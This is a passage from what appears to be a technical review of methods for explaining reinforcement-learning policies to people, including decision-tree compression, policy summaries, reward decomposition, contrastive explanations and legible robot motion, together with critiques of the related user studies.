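where $|X|$ is the number of options and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. For the robot at the door, with $\alpha = 0.4$, the 0.7 chance of waiting would look like 0.5, and each of the three moves that the robot never makes there would seem to have an 8% chance. Security researchers still use this formula, for example in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021).

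In two of the four sets of payoffs, the pirates did significantly better when the planner assumed a constant pull towards equality, even against thieves who had seen 5 or 20 rounds or the exact probabilities. In one of these sets, when thieves saw the exact probabilities, the pirates lost an average of 0.33 points per game, compared with 2.19 under the planner that assumed perfect thieves. But in a third set, the planner that assumed perfect thieves did best when thieves saw the exact probabilities. Assuming a pull towards equality therefore helps in some games but not all. The experiment recorded only which door people chose, so they may have read the probabilities correctly and then chosen badly.

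People also lean towards equal odds in their own play. *How do people play against Nash opponents in games* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reports that, in a zero-sum game, equal probabilities fitted more people's play than the game's equilibrium did.

Most studies of explanations for larger policies don't test whether people understand randomised choice. *RACCER* (2023) used a stochastic grid world but asked people to predict only the next action. In a user study for *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the baseline display highlighted only each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. If a robot took the fast route 60% of the time, a display like that would highlight only the fast route. A better test would show people a stochastic policy with many states, ask them to estimate its action probabilities and chance of success, and score their answers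 against the true values.

### Robots that state their confidence

The evidence is better on robots that explain their uncertainty about the world. Wang and colleagues had people search eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time but prevented death if the building held a threat. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

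The robot gave either its verdict alone or the verdict with an explanation. Some explanations reported the readings of two or three sensors. Others stated a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The faulty robot's confidence dropped when its sensors disagreed, so the number warned people about some of its mistakes. With this robot, the results were:

| Explanation | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
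|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 3.66 |
| Two sensors | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Three sensors | 93.7% | 87.0% | 5.71 |
| Confidence level | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.51 |

The two-sensor explanation didn't help because it left people unsure what to do when the camera reported nothing. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures.

The benefit for the faulty robot is large, though the comparison has flaws. The researchers added the three-sensor and confidence groups in a second round, after seeing the first results. They analysed 202 of 220 participants, and all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. They also measured understanding only by asking participants to rate their own. People who saw confidence levels felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the levels did not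 describe how it worked and could not have revealed that the camera was broken.

These results cover only uncertainty about the world, not randomness in the robot's choices. The robot was unsure whether a building was safe, but given its beliefs it always chose the action with the highest expected reward. A robot that randomises would also have to explain the odds of its own actions, and a listener could easily mistake "I am 50% likely to take the fast route" for "I am 50% confident that the fast route is clear".

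### Restricting the planner

Designers can avoid much of this by requiring a deterministic policy. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) argues that stochastic policies can behave undesirably, for example if a self-driving car changed lanes at random. Delgrange and colleagues add that randomness makes faults harder to reproduce and debug, and that people in medicine and product design often dislike it.

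Requiring a deterministic policy makes planning harder. A planner can efficiently find the best stochastic policy under a limit on expected cost, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. McMahan gives an efficient algorithm for finding near-optimal deterministic policies, which answers a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm handles only one limit at a time, either on expected cost or on the cost of every run.

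Requiring a deterministic policy can also reduce the value a planner achieves. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measured this loss on six standard test problems with hidden states and a budget. When the number of steps was fixed in advance, the loss was very small on four of the six. The other two were grid problems, where the budget could block a deterministic agent's route to the reward. When the process had no fixed end, many deterministic policies did substantially worse. This is probably because a policy with a fixed end can prescribe different actions at different steps, which lets it spread actions that use the budget, such as inspections, over time. Without a fixed end, the policies in the study had to prescribe the same action whenever the agent held the same beliefs. Even so, in the largest problem,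 the loss was no more than 1% for at least 80% of starting points.

In the two-route example, the robot loses 3 of the 7 points under the restriction. If it can keep track of the date, it can recover them by taking the fast route on even days and the slow one on odd days. This policy is deterministic, earns 7 on average and is much easier to explain than a coin toss. However, everyone who travels on an even day faces an accident probability of 0.10. An opponent could also learn the schedule, so it would not suit airport patrols, which are randomised to make them unpredictable.

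Another approach is to let the agent randomise while it learns and then switch the randomness off. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of this switch, assuming that values change smoothly with the policy's settings. When the choice is between two separate routes, the switch can change the values a lot. If the limit on accident probability were 0.06, the best mixture would take the fast route 60% of the time. Keeping only the more likely action would send every trip down the fast route, with an accident probability of 0.10.

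Light mixing, in which an agent draws one deterministic policy from a small set at the start of a run and follows it to the end, is a compromise. Main and Randour show that it can match any achievable combination of expected payoffs, as long as those payoffs are finite under every policy. The set needs at most one more policy than there are objectives, so two objectives need at most three policies. An observer who learns which policy was drawn still has to understand that policy and the role of chance in the world, but no longer has to reason about randomness in the agent's own choices.

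## Compressing a policy into a small decision tree or diagram

Even without randomness, the delivery robot's policy has 8,000 entries. Many give the same action for similar states, so a decision tree can often express the policy more briefly. A tree has yes-or-no tests, such as "is the battery at 3 or below?", and leaves, which name actions. To find the action for a state, a reader starts with the test at the top (the root) and follows the answers down to a leaf. Researchers usually measure a tree's size by counting its nodes, which are its tests and leaves.

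### From a table to a tree

Suppose the robot is in a cell with the dock to its west and the door to its east. With nine usable battery levels and the door open or shut, this cell has 18 possible states. The policy sends the robot west to charge when the battery is at 3 or below. Otherwise, the robot goes east if the door is open and stays put if it is shut. The robot takes each of these three actions in six states.

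The standard algorithm turns this table into a tree as follows:

1. If every state in the table has the same action, make a leaf with that action and stop.
2. If not, score each possible test by how well it separates the actions.
3. Add the best test to the tree and split the table into the states that pass it and the states that fail it.
4. Repeat the process for each part.

The usual score is entropy,

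$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of states with action $a$. It is zero when all the states have the same action. The 18 states start at 1.58. Splitting them by the door leaves an average of 0.92, while splitting them by whether the battery is at 3 or below leaves 0.67, because one side then contains only "west". The algorithm therefore tests the battery first and the door second, which gives a tree of five nodes. Testing the door first would take seven, since the battery test would have to appear on both sides.

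Picking the best test at each step doesn't always give the smallest tree. If the right action depends on whether exactly one of two doors is open, neither door is informative on its own, and the algorithm may start with an irrelevant test. Finding the smallest tree means comparing combinations of tests. Kinská and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve it efficiently for every table.

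Policies trained by trial and error are often neural networks, with no table to start from. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* describes the usual workaround of running the network, recording its action in each state it visits, and fitting a tree to the records. But the tree's mistakes can take it to states the network never visited. A better method is to run the tree, record what the network would do in the states the tree reaches, and fit the tree again.

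### Dropping decisions that do not matter

An exact tree has to reproduce every entry in the table, so a few odd states can add many nodes, even though those states often hardly affect the outcome. Kinská and colleagues built dtControl2+ε to take advantage of this. The user supplies a model, an objective and an allowed loss ε, and the tool searches for a small tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of optimal.

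The tool first computes the best value and an optimal policy. Where it can, it then lists several acceptable actions for a state, because states can share a leaf if they have an acceptable action in common. It accepts an optimal action only if the action has some chance of bringing the robot closer to the goal. Otherwise, the robot could loop forever. Suppose that from each of two neighbouring cells, the robot can move to the recipient or to the other cell. All four moves keep the chance of delivery at 1, since the robot can always deliver later, but a robot that always chose the other cell would never deliver. If all the actions in a state are equally good, the tool also accepts a random choice among them, which eventually makes progress.

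Next, the tool drops a state from the table if any of these is true:

- The robot can't reach it from the start using the accepted actions.
- Every available action is acceptable there.
- The best and worst possible behaviour from there differ in value by less than ε.
- The robot is certain to end up in the same later state whatever it does, with the same reward along the way.

Across the test models, these steps kept less than 1% of the states in the table on average. Any policy that agrees with the remaining table is within ε of the best.

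The tool then builds the tree, whose tests can compare variables with constants or use conditions from the model's own description. It may stop splitting before all the states in a branch share an action. The leaf then gets the action with the most support, with important states given more weight. If the tree has fewer than 50 nodes, the tool also prunes it. It takes each test whose two branches both end in leaves, tries replacing it with a single leaf, and computes the value of the resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that loses the least value and repeats until any further replacement would lose more than ε. Stopping the splitting early can break the guarantee, so the tool checks the finished tree's value and builds a more exact tree if the loss is too large.

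Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside grid. The robot has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. The optimal policy for even this small problem has dozens of entries.

| Tree | Nodes | Loss in probability of reaching the site |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the optimal policy | 33 | 0 |
| Irrelevant states dropped | 21 | 0 |
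| ε = 0.001 | 5 | At most 0.001 |

The drop from 33 to 21 comes from facts about the model, such as the robot never entering the column $x = 0$ under the optimal policy. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. This policy is slightly worse than the optimal one because a robot that goes up when it should go right may slide down repeatedly and hit an obstacle.

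### How small the trees get

The tool's main test covered 38 models, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. The tool found trees this small for 15 models when no loss was allowed, 28 when a loss of up to one in a million was allowed, and 30 when the limit was 0.01. Some of the increase from 15 to 28 may be due to numerical instability, which prevented the tool from handling some models when no loss was allowed.

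Its trees were always smaller than those of its predecessor, dtControl 2, and more than 100 times smaller for 12 models. For 23 models, they were at most half the size of those from dtNESt, the strongest competitor. These figures use the smallest tree from 12 settings, so someone who runs the tool once may get a larger one. The two competitors also had to match the optimal value exactly, because dtControl 2 can't use an allowed loss and dtNESt mostly failed when given one.

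For 18 models, allowing a loss of 0.01 reduced the tree to a single node. One was a protocol in which five processes compete for a shared resource, and the goal was for a particular process to reach a certain step. The predecessor's tree for this model had 171,373 nodes. Nearly all of them recorded decisions that made no difference, because the process can still reach that step with certainty whatever choices come first. A reader of the full tree would have been unlikely to notice this. A tiny tree is much less informative when the best achievable probability is itself below the allowed loss ε, because every policy is then close enough and the tool returns a trivial tree.

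### Searching for the best shallow tree

Another approach is to choose the tree's size first and look for the best policy that a tree of that size can represent. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, limit the tree's depth, which is the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf. In their example, a robot crosses a slippery maze. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best policy with a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner, but makes poor moves if the robot slips into that corner anyway.

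Their tool, dtPaynt, starts with the best policy of any kind and uses a logic solver to check whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent it. If not, it splits the candidate trees into groups and searches each group the same way. It skips a group if the upper bound on how well its policies can perform is no higher than the performance of the best tree found so far.

This approach can find small trees that compressing a given policy would miss. In some experiments, one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that a standard planner returns doesn't fit in a tree of depth 5. A problem can have many optimal policies, so how readable the compressed tree is may depend on which one the planner returns.

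The tool can also shrink an existing tree. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance. Including leaves, the smaller tree has 45 nodes, three times the limit that Kinská and colleagues use for an explainable tree. For another protocol, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a tree with 10 tests, about 38 times smaller than dtControl's, but it achieved only 93% of the optimal performance.

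The search becomes slow when a good policy needs a larger tree. In the comparison by Kinská and colleagues, dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 models within 20 minutes, and its tree was larger than theirs for 9 of those. Combining the two methods seems sensible, since theirs narrows down the decisions that matter and dtPaynt searches intensively for a small tree.

### Merging repeated parts

A tree has to repeat a group of tests everywhere they apply. If the delivery robot follows the same door rules in two corridors, the tree may contain two copies of those rules. A diagram can keep one copy and connect both branches to it. Binary decision diagrams, like those used to compress the ACAS Xu tables, do this, but they usually encode numbers in binary and test one bit at a time. This makes them hard to read, because a test on the third bit of a battery reading would mean little to most people.

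In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) combine the merging used in decision diagrams with the more readable tests of a decision tree. They build a tree, collect its tests, put them in a fixed order and construct a diagram that merges identical parts. Then they try other orders to make the diagram smaller. They also remove impossible branches, such as one that requires a temperature both at most 19 and above 20.

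Every path through the diagram has to follow the same sequence of tests, which is a drawback because a tree can use whichever test is most helpful in each branch. Still, in half of Chakraborty and colleagues' cases, the diagrams were no larger than the trees. Binary decision diagrams are usually larger than trees, and the new diagrams closed 88% of that gap on average. Chakraborty and colleagues expect merging to help readers for the same reason that programmers avoid duplicated code. That is plausible, but a reader also has to keep track of several paths that lead to the same part. Their experiments compare only sizes.

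### What a small tree leaves out

The allowed loss is an average over runs from the starting state, so a tree can be very bad in rare states. Suppose one run in 2,000 passes through a state where the tree always causes a crash. This lowers the probability of success by at most 0.0005, which is within an allowance of 0.001. A safety reviewer might care about that state more than any other, but nothing in the tree would mark it.

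States that the model treats as unreachable are a related problem. If someone carries the hillside robot to the column $x = 0$, the tree still gives an action, but the method never checked whether that action was any good because it assumed the robot couldn't get there.

Small trees can also hide randomness. Each leaf names one action, so a tree of this kind can't represent a policy in which the robot takes the fast route half the time, even when a limit on accidents makes that policy the best one. dtControl2+ε avoids this problem by handling objectives for which some deterministic policy is optimal. However, if a leaf names an unavailable action, both dtControl2+ε and dtPaynt choose at random among the available ones, so the tree doesn't need tests to work out which actions are available. A one-node tree labelled "east" may therefore describe a robot that often moves at random. Andriushchenko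 and colleagues point out that a list of available actions usually exists separately, and a reader would need it to see where the robot moves at random.

The tests in a tree may be hard to interpret. *ReShap* fits trees to neural networks that play video games. In its tree for Ms. Pac-Man, one path checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. The features are outputs of another neural network and have no stated meaning, so the path gives a reader no idea why the agent chooses that action. A path of the same length in its tree for landing a spacecraft is easier to understand, because it checks the vertical speed, the rotation and the vertical speed again before firing the main engine.

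The printed trees in *ReShap* also leave out detail because they stop at depth three to be legible, while the reported scores come from the full trees. The leaf for action 7 covers 76,141 recorded states, and in 242 of them the original network output a different action.

A tree that replaces another policy may also behave differently from it. In the spacecraft task, one tree matched the original network in 78% of states but got only 45.6% of its score, while a weighted formula matched it in 73% of states and got 198.4% of its score. A few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin a landing, and a replacement that scores higher than the original is not a faithful description of it. Such differences matter less for the trees from dtControl2+ε, as long as the tree itself controls the robot.

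### Tests of whether people understand the trees

The studies of dtControl2+ε, dtPaynt and predicate decision diagrams measure the size and performance of the resulting tree or diagram. They don't test whether people understand it, and the 15-node limit is a convention.

A tree's size also affects the effort of reading the whole policy more than the effort of following one decision. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, but finding the action for one state takes only ten of them. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* therefore uses running time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and program size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The study compared about 40,000 policies and found that no type had the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

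Its evidence from people is indirect. The stand-ins gave results similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. Those studies mostly looked at classifiers, which make one-off predictions, so they didn't ask people to follow a series of actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves instead and finds that some pruning doesn't reduce reward. It acknowledges that user studies are still needed to show whether the smaller trees are easier to understand.

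Two closely related studies tested people on decision trees that represent policies. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an agent's choice and uses the estimates to fit a simpler policy. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out the agent's action in four states. *ReShap* gave 50 people the same kind of task, also with four questions. Both studies recorded answers, response times and trust ratings.

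| Study | People | Task | Accuracy stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | 30 | Find the action in four states using one tree | None |
| *ReShap* | 50 | Find the action in four states using one tree | None; charts of answers |
| *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* | 0 | Computer measurements only | Not applicable |

Even perfect accuracy would be weak evidence of understanding. One question in *ReShap* gives feature 12 as 6,892.513, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 2 as 6,187.522. Three comparisons on the tree from Qian and Zhao lead from these numbers to action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can answer correctly without knowing what the features mean or what action 7 does. Neither study gave a comparison group a different format, so the results couldn't show that a tree helps more than a table or a formula.

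The questions in *ReShap* also don't seem to fit its own tree. That tree starts with a test on feature 13, but none of the four questions includes that feature. The features and the size of the numbers in the questions match Qian and Zhao's tree instead. So the 50 people were probably reading that older tree, in which case the study provides no evidence about the new one.

Research on related formats gives some reason for caution. Siu, Leahy and Mann found that laying out formal constraints as a tree did not help people check them. In a study of 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found that a new summary of how several agents work together helped people answer questions about the agents' coordination. But people's ratings showed little preference for it over a flowchart-like display, possibly because the flowchart was more familiar. People may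 also be comfortable with a tree because it is familiar, whether or not it helps them predict what the agent will do.

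## Showing people selected behaviour and explanations

People can learn about a policy by watching the agent act instead of reading a tree. They learn slowly from ordinary runs because most of what happens in them is routine. A policy summary is a small set of clips that an algorithm picks from many recorded runs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) identifies four ways to explain a whole policy: summaries, readable models, visual analysis tools, and readable policies such as trees. Other methods explain a single choice, for example by listing the rewards the agent expects from it.

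### Choosing which moments to show

HIGHLIGHTS, a summary algorithm from 2018, looks for states where the choice of action matters most. It relies on action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

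Suppose the delivery robot is ten moves from the recipient and never turns back to charge once it has set off. On open floor with a full battery, a move towards the recipient has a value of 90 (100 for the delivery minus ten steps). A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps and has a value of 88, so the state's importance is 2. If the robot is instead on a dock at the same distance with its battery at 1, staying to charge has a value of about 40. Driving away from the recipient has a value of about −184, because the battery will almost certainly go flat. The importance of this state is 224, so a viewer would see it rather than the open floor.

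HIGHLIGHTS scores the states in the recorded runs and shows a short clip around each of the highest-scoring ones. A variant skips states that closely resemble those already chosen. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used this variant for Ms. Pac-Man and changed the score to the gap between the best and second-best action values. The game has redundant actions that agents ignore and that always have low values, which would make unimportant states look important under the original score. But the new score can be low in dangerous states. If the robot has one battery level left and is midway between two docks, heading for either one is equally good, so the state scores zero even though driving past both docks would strand the robot.

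### When two agents differ in ordinary states

Suppose two delivery robots charge in exactly the same way, but one makes ten wrong moves on open floor in every run. It loses 2 points for each wrong move, so it earns 20 fewer points per run than the other robot. None of the states where it makes these moves scores above 2, so both summaries show the same clips of careful charging.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS for comparing agents. It works as follows:

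1. Run one agent, and check at every step what the other agent would do in the same state.
2. If their actions differ, let the second agent continue alone from that state for a few steps, then return it to the first agent's run.
3. Compare the states that the two agents reached, and show both branches together where the difference is largest.
4. Repeat with the agents' roles swapped.

The algorithm rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' values for each end state, and scores the disagreement as the difference between the two sums. If both agents value one end state at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the score is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right but they end up in the same place, the score is zero.

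Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, using three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. In all three pairings, people who saw the disagreement clips picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group rejected the best agent as "indecisive", apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping about between logs. Some of the benefit may come from the layout, since the disagreement clips showed both agents on one screen, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched separate videos.

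In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more priority to things like speed or keeping its distance. The disagreement clips had a significant advantage in one comparison, mainly because one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show its agent only in the bottom lane. The disagreement algorithm makes both agents always take their highest-valued action, so it can't show how two agents differ in the way they randomise.

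### Judging whether an update helped

People who correct an agent similarly have to compare its old and new policies. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava. In each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the person's corrections so far. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The first saw them on the board they had just corrected, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group only read a notice of the update and had to accept it.

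The right choice was the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. In the group that had to accept updates, the updates improved this average 65% of the time. When an update made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. But when an update helped, those who saw the corrected board more often made the right choice for that board, 89.8% of the time compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference.

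The system needed the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. The researchers had written this rule and shown it to participants, but people often correct real robots because nobody has managed to write such a rule down.

### Showing the rewards behind a choice

Clips show what an agent does but not why. Reward decomposition splits each action value by type of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

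where each $c$ is one type, such as delivery or a flat battery. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, and the user sees the parts as a bar chart. For the delivery robot on a dock with its battery at 4 and the recipient ten moves away, the parts would be roughly:

| Type of reward | Charge one level, then go | Go now |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 97 | 88 |
| Flat battery | −7 | −24 |
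| Time | −20 | −10 |
| Total | 70 | 54 |

The robot charges because charging gains 26 points from a safer trip and loses only 10 for the time it takes. If the designer had set the penalty for a flat battery too low, the second row would show it.

Septon and colleagues tested these charts together with HIGHLIGHTS. After screening, the study included 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards mattered more to an agent, or whether it was indifferent between them. The researchers chose states either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random, and showed them either as videos or as still images with bar charts.

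The charts improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than random ones only in Ms. Pac-Man, and using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the states for the charts made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when the agent's rewards were close in value. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with charts of HIGHLIGHTS states and 44% with charts of random states. With videos alone, they were right 26% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS states and 18% with random ones.

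The charts almost give the answer to this particular question, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. A person who knows that the robot gives more weight to its battery than to time still has to work out what it will do at the shut door.

### Why this and not that

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind, as when they ask why a robot charged instead of leaving. A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with that alternative. The same approach can describe a whole policy by stating only where it differs from one the person already knows.

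Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, using decision trees for moving through a 20-by-20 maze. Participants first memorised a simple rule attributed to a player named Alice, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked. A complete tree had an action at every leaf. A contrastive tree had an action only where the agent differed from Alice, and a reference to her rule everywhere else. Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and large ones had 9 or 10. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The rest predicted the agent's action in eight states.

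| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significant advantage of complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Rated easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Faster and rated easier |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Faster |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |

No difference in accuracy was significant. Contrastive trees had no significant advantage on any measure, even when they were half the size, perhaps because recalling Alice's rule took effort. They could have an advantage with much larger policies, since a complete tree with hundreds of leaves would be very hard to follow. They could also work better for a warehouse worker, who would know their own routine far better than participants knew Alice's.

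### Explaining a planner's trade-offs

When a planner has several objectives, it is useful to contrast its chosen policy with policies that balance those objectives differently. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* uses a robot that weighs travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the planner looks for another policy that does noticeably better on it and gives up as little as possible on the others. The robot then uses a template to say what it could improve and by how much, show the alternative route, and explain what would get worse and that the gain is not worth the loss. If an objective doesn't conflict with any other, the robot says that the result for that objective is already the best possible.

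A user can infer bounds on the robot's priorities from these statements. If the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4, it must count one collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of delay (5 ÷ 0.4). A user who thinks a collision is only as bad as 10 minutes of delay can then see that the robot's priorities differ from theirs.

In the study, 99 people received a price for each objective, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected results, and half of the participants also saw the explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, which would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to 79%.

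Part of this gain probably comes just from seeing the alternatives. If one of the listed routes was cheaper at the given prices, participants could reject the robot's choice by arithmetic alone. Comparing routes this way is still useful for checking whether a planner has the right priorities, but the participants had exact prices, and most people don't know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision.

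### Identifying goals and following a team

An explanation of one choice may reveal little about the agent's goal. In the Ms. Pac-Man test by Towers and colleagues, where people picked an agent's goal from four options, accuracy depended heavily on the goal. With video clips, people recognised the agent that chased energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. They recognised the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, and often mistook it for the pill chaser. Forecasts of upcoming rewards helped people identify the agent trained to lose a life (50.5%) but hardly worked for the others. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. With highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People apparently saw which parts of the screen mattered to the agent and assumed they mattered for the same reasons they would to a human player.

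With several agents, people also have to follow who does what and in what order. The summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* are diagrams of one run, with a node for each task and an arrow wherever one task must have come before another. For nine agents with seven tasks, a diagram has 8 nodes, while flowcharts of everything the agents did over 100 runs have 534. Participants saw the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with these plans and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

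A second study, with 21 people, tested answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do next. When agents act separately, the records may not show the order in which they finish tasks, so some answers use "may" to describe a task that might have to come first. People predicted behaviour better with these answers for all three types of question. The comparison answers listed only conditions that were certain, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra information. Still, it is one of the few tests of explanations with explicit wording that more than one thing could happen.

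### Teaching a policy

A teaching program can choose examples according to what the learner is likely to believe. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, represent those beliefs as probabilities over possible policies. When the learner sees the robot take action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of each candidate $e$ changes to

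$$b'(e) \propto \pi_e(a \mid s)\, b(e).$$

Suppose a learner thinks the delivery robot charges either at level 3 and below or at level 5 and below. Seeing it charge at level 2 doesn't help, because both rules predict that. Seeing it drive past a dock at level 4 rules out the second rule, so the program should show what the robot does at level 4.

In the study, 24 people learned about three robots from 25 examples each. Depending on the robot, a program chose the examples, the learner chose them by setting up situations, or the learner mixed the two. They then predicted the robot's action in 20 states and averaged 75%. For a robot that sorted recycling, they scored 90% with the mixed method and 68% when the program chose all the examples. Across the three robots, however, the teaching method had no significant effect on these predictions (p = 0.17). Only eight people learned about each robot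 by each method, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The size of the state space poorly predicted how hard a robot's behaviour was to understand. Many people quickly understood the recycling robot, which had about 80,000 states. A navigation robot with 400 states was the hardest to understand, probably because it sometimes drove backwards and oddly preferred certain doors.

In classrooms, students often remember material better after finding and correcting mistakes. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with two simulated robots and 39 people. During practice, one group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and a third corrected a wrong route and explained the error. Thirty people returned about a day later for a second test. The average number of correct answers rose in the second and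 third groups and fell in the first, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.59), and the study supported none of its six hypotheses. The data therefore don't establish the thesis's claim that explaining and correcting improved retention.

The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who had to give them, 15 reasoned mainly about the robot's rewards and penalties, such as the penalty for driving through mud. These 15 mostly did better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the task. Narayan suggests that this kind of reasoning may help, or that people who are good at the task may tend to reason this way.

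### Acting so that the goal is easier to guess

The agent can also change its behaviour to make itself easier to understand. Roboticists call behaviour legible if an observer can infer the goal from the first part of a movement. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, start from a standard measure of this. The probability that an observer assigns to goal $g$ after seeing the movement $\xi$ from $x_0$ to $x_t$ is

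$$P(g \mid \xi) \propto P(g)\, \exp\!\big(-[\,C(\xi) + C(x_t \to g) - C(x_0 \to g)\,]\big),$$

where $C(\xi)$ is the cost so far and the other two terms are the costs of the best routes to $g$ from the present position and from the start. The bracket is the length of the detour if $g$ is really the goal.

Suppose one possible recipient is six cells north and three west of the robot, and another is six north and three east. After two moves north, the robot is still on a shortest route to both, so an observer who initially gave each recipient a 50% probability still does. After two moves west instead, the robot is still on a shortest route to the western recipient, but its route to the eastern one would be four moves longer than necessary. The observer's probability for the western recipient rises to $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%. Moving west first doesn't delay the robot, since both routes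 to the western recipient take nine moves. In other layouts, the robot has to take a longer route to make its goal clear early.

An earlier method for uncertain environments made the planner track the observer's beliefs, which is too slow for large problems. Faria and colleagues instead build legibility into the reward function, so an ordinary planner can compute the policy. They also describe earlier experiments in which a robot served water to groups of three people. When the robot used only efficient movements, people were sometimes unsure whose turn it was and got in each other's way. Legible movements helped, but from some seats they seemed to point at the wrong person until the researchers accounted for viewpoints.

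An observer who already knows the robot's possible goals can infer its current goal from legible behaviour, but not what it will do when the battery runs low.

### Accuracy, confidence and satisfaction

Many of these studies also asked people how confident or satisfied they were. The answers often failed to follow accuracy.

| Study | Correct answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | Better with disagreement clips | No significant difference in confidence or satisfaction |
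| Septon and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Best with reward charts | About the same for charts and HIGHLIGHTS videos |
| Solomon and colleagues | More harmful updates caught on the board with the largest difference | Satisfaction of 4.90, against 4.98 for the corrected board |
| Multi-agent diagrams | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 | Higher on one of seven scales |
| Multi-agent answers to questions | Better for all three types | Higher on all seven scales |
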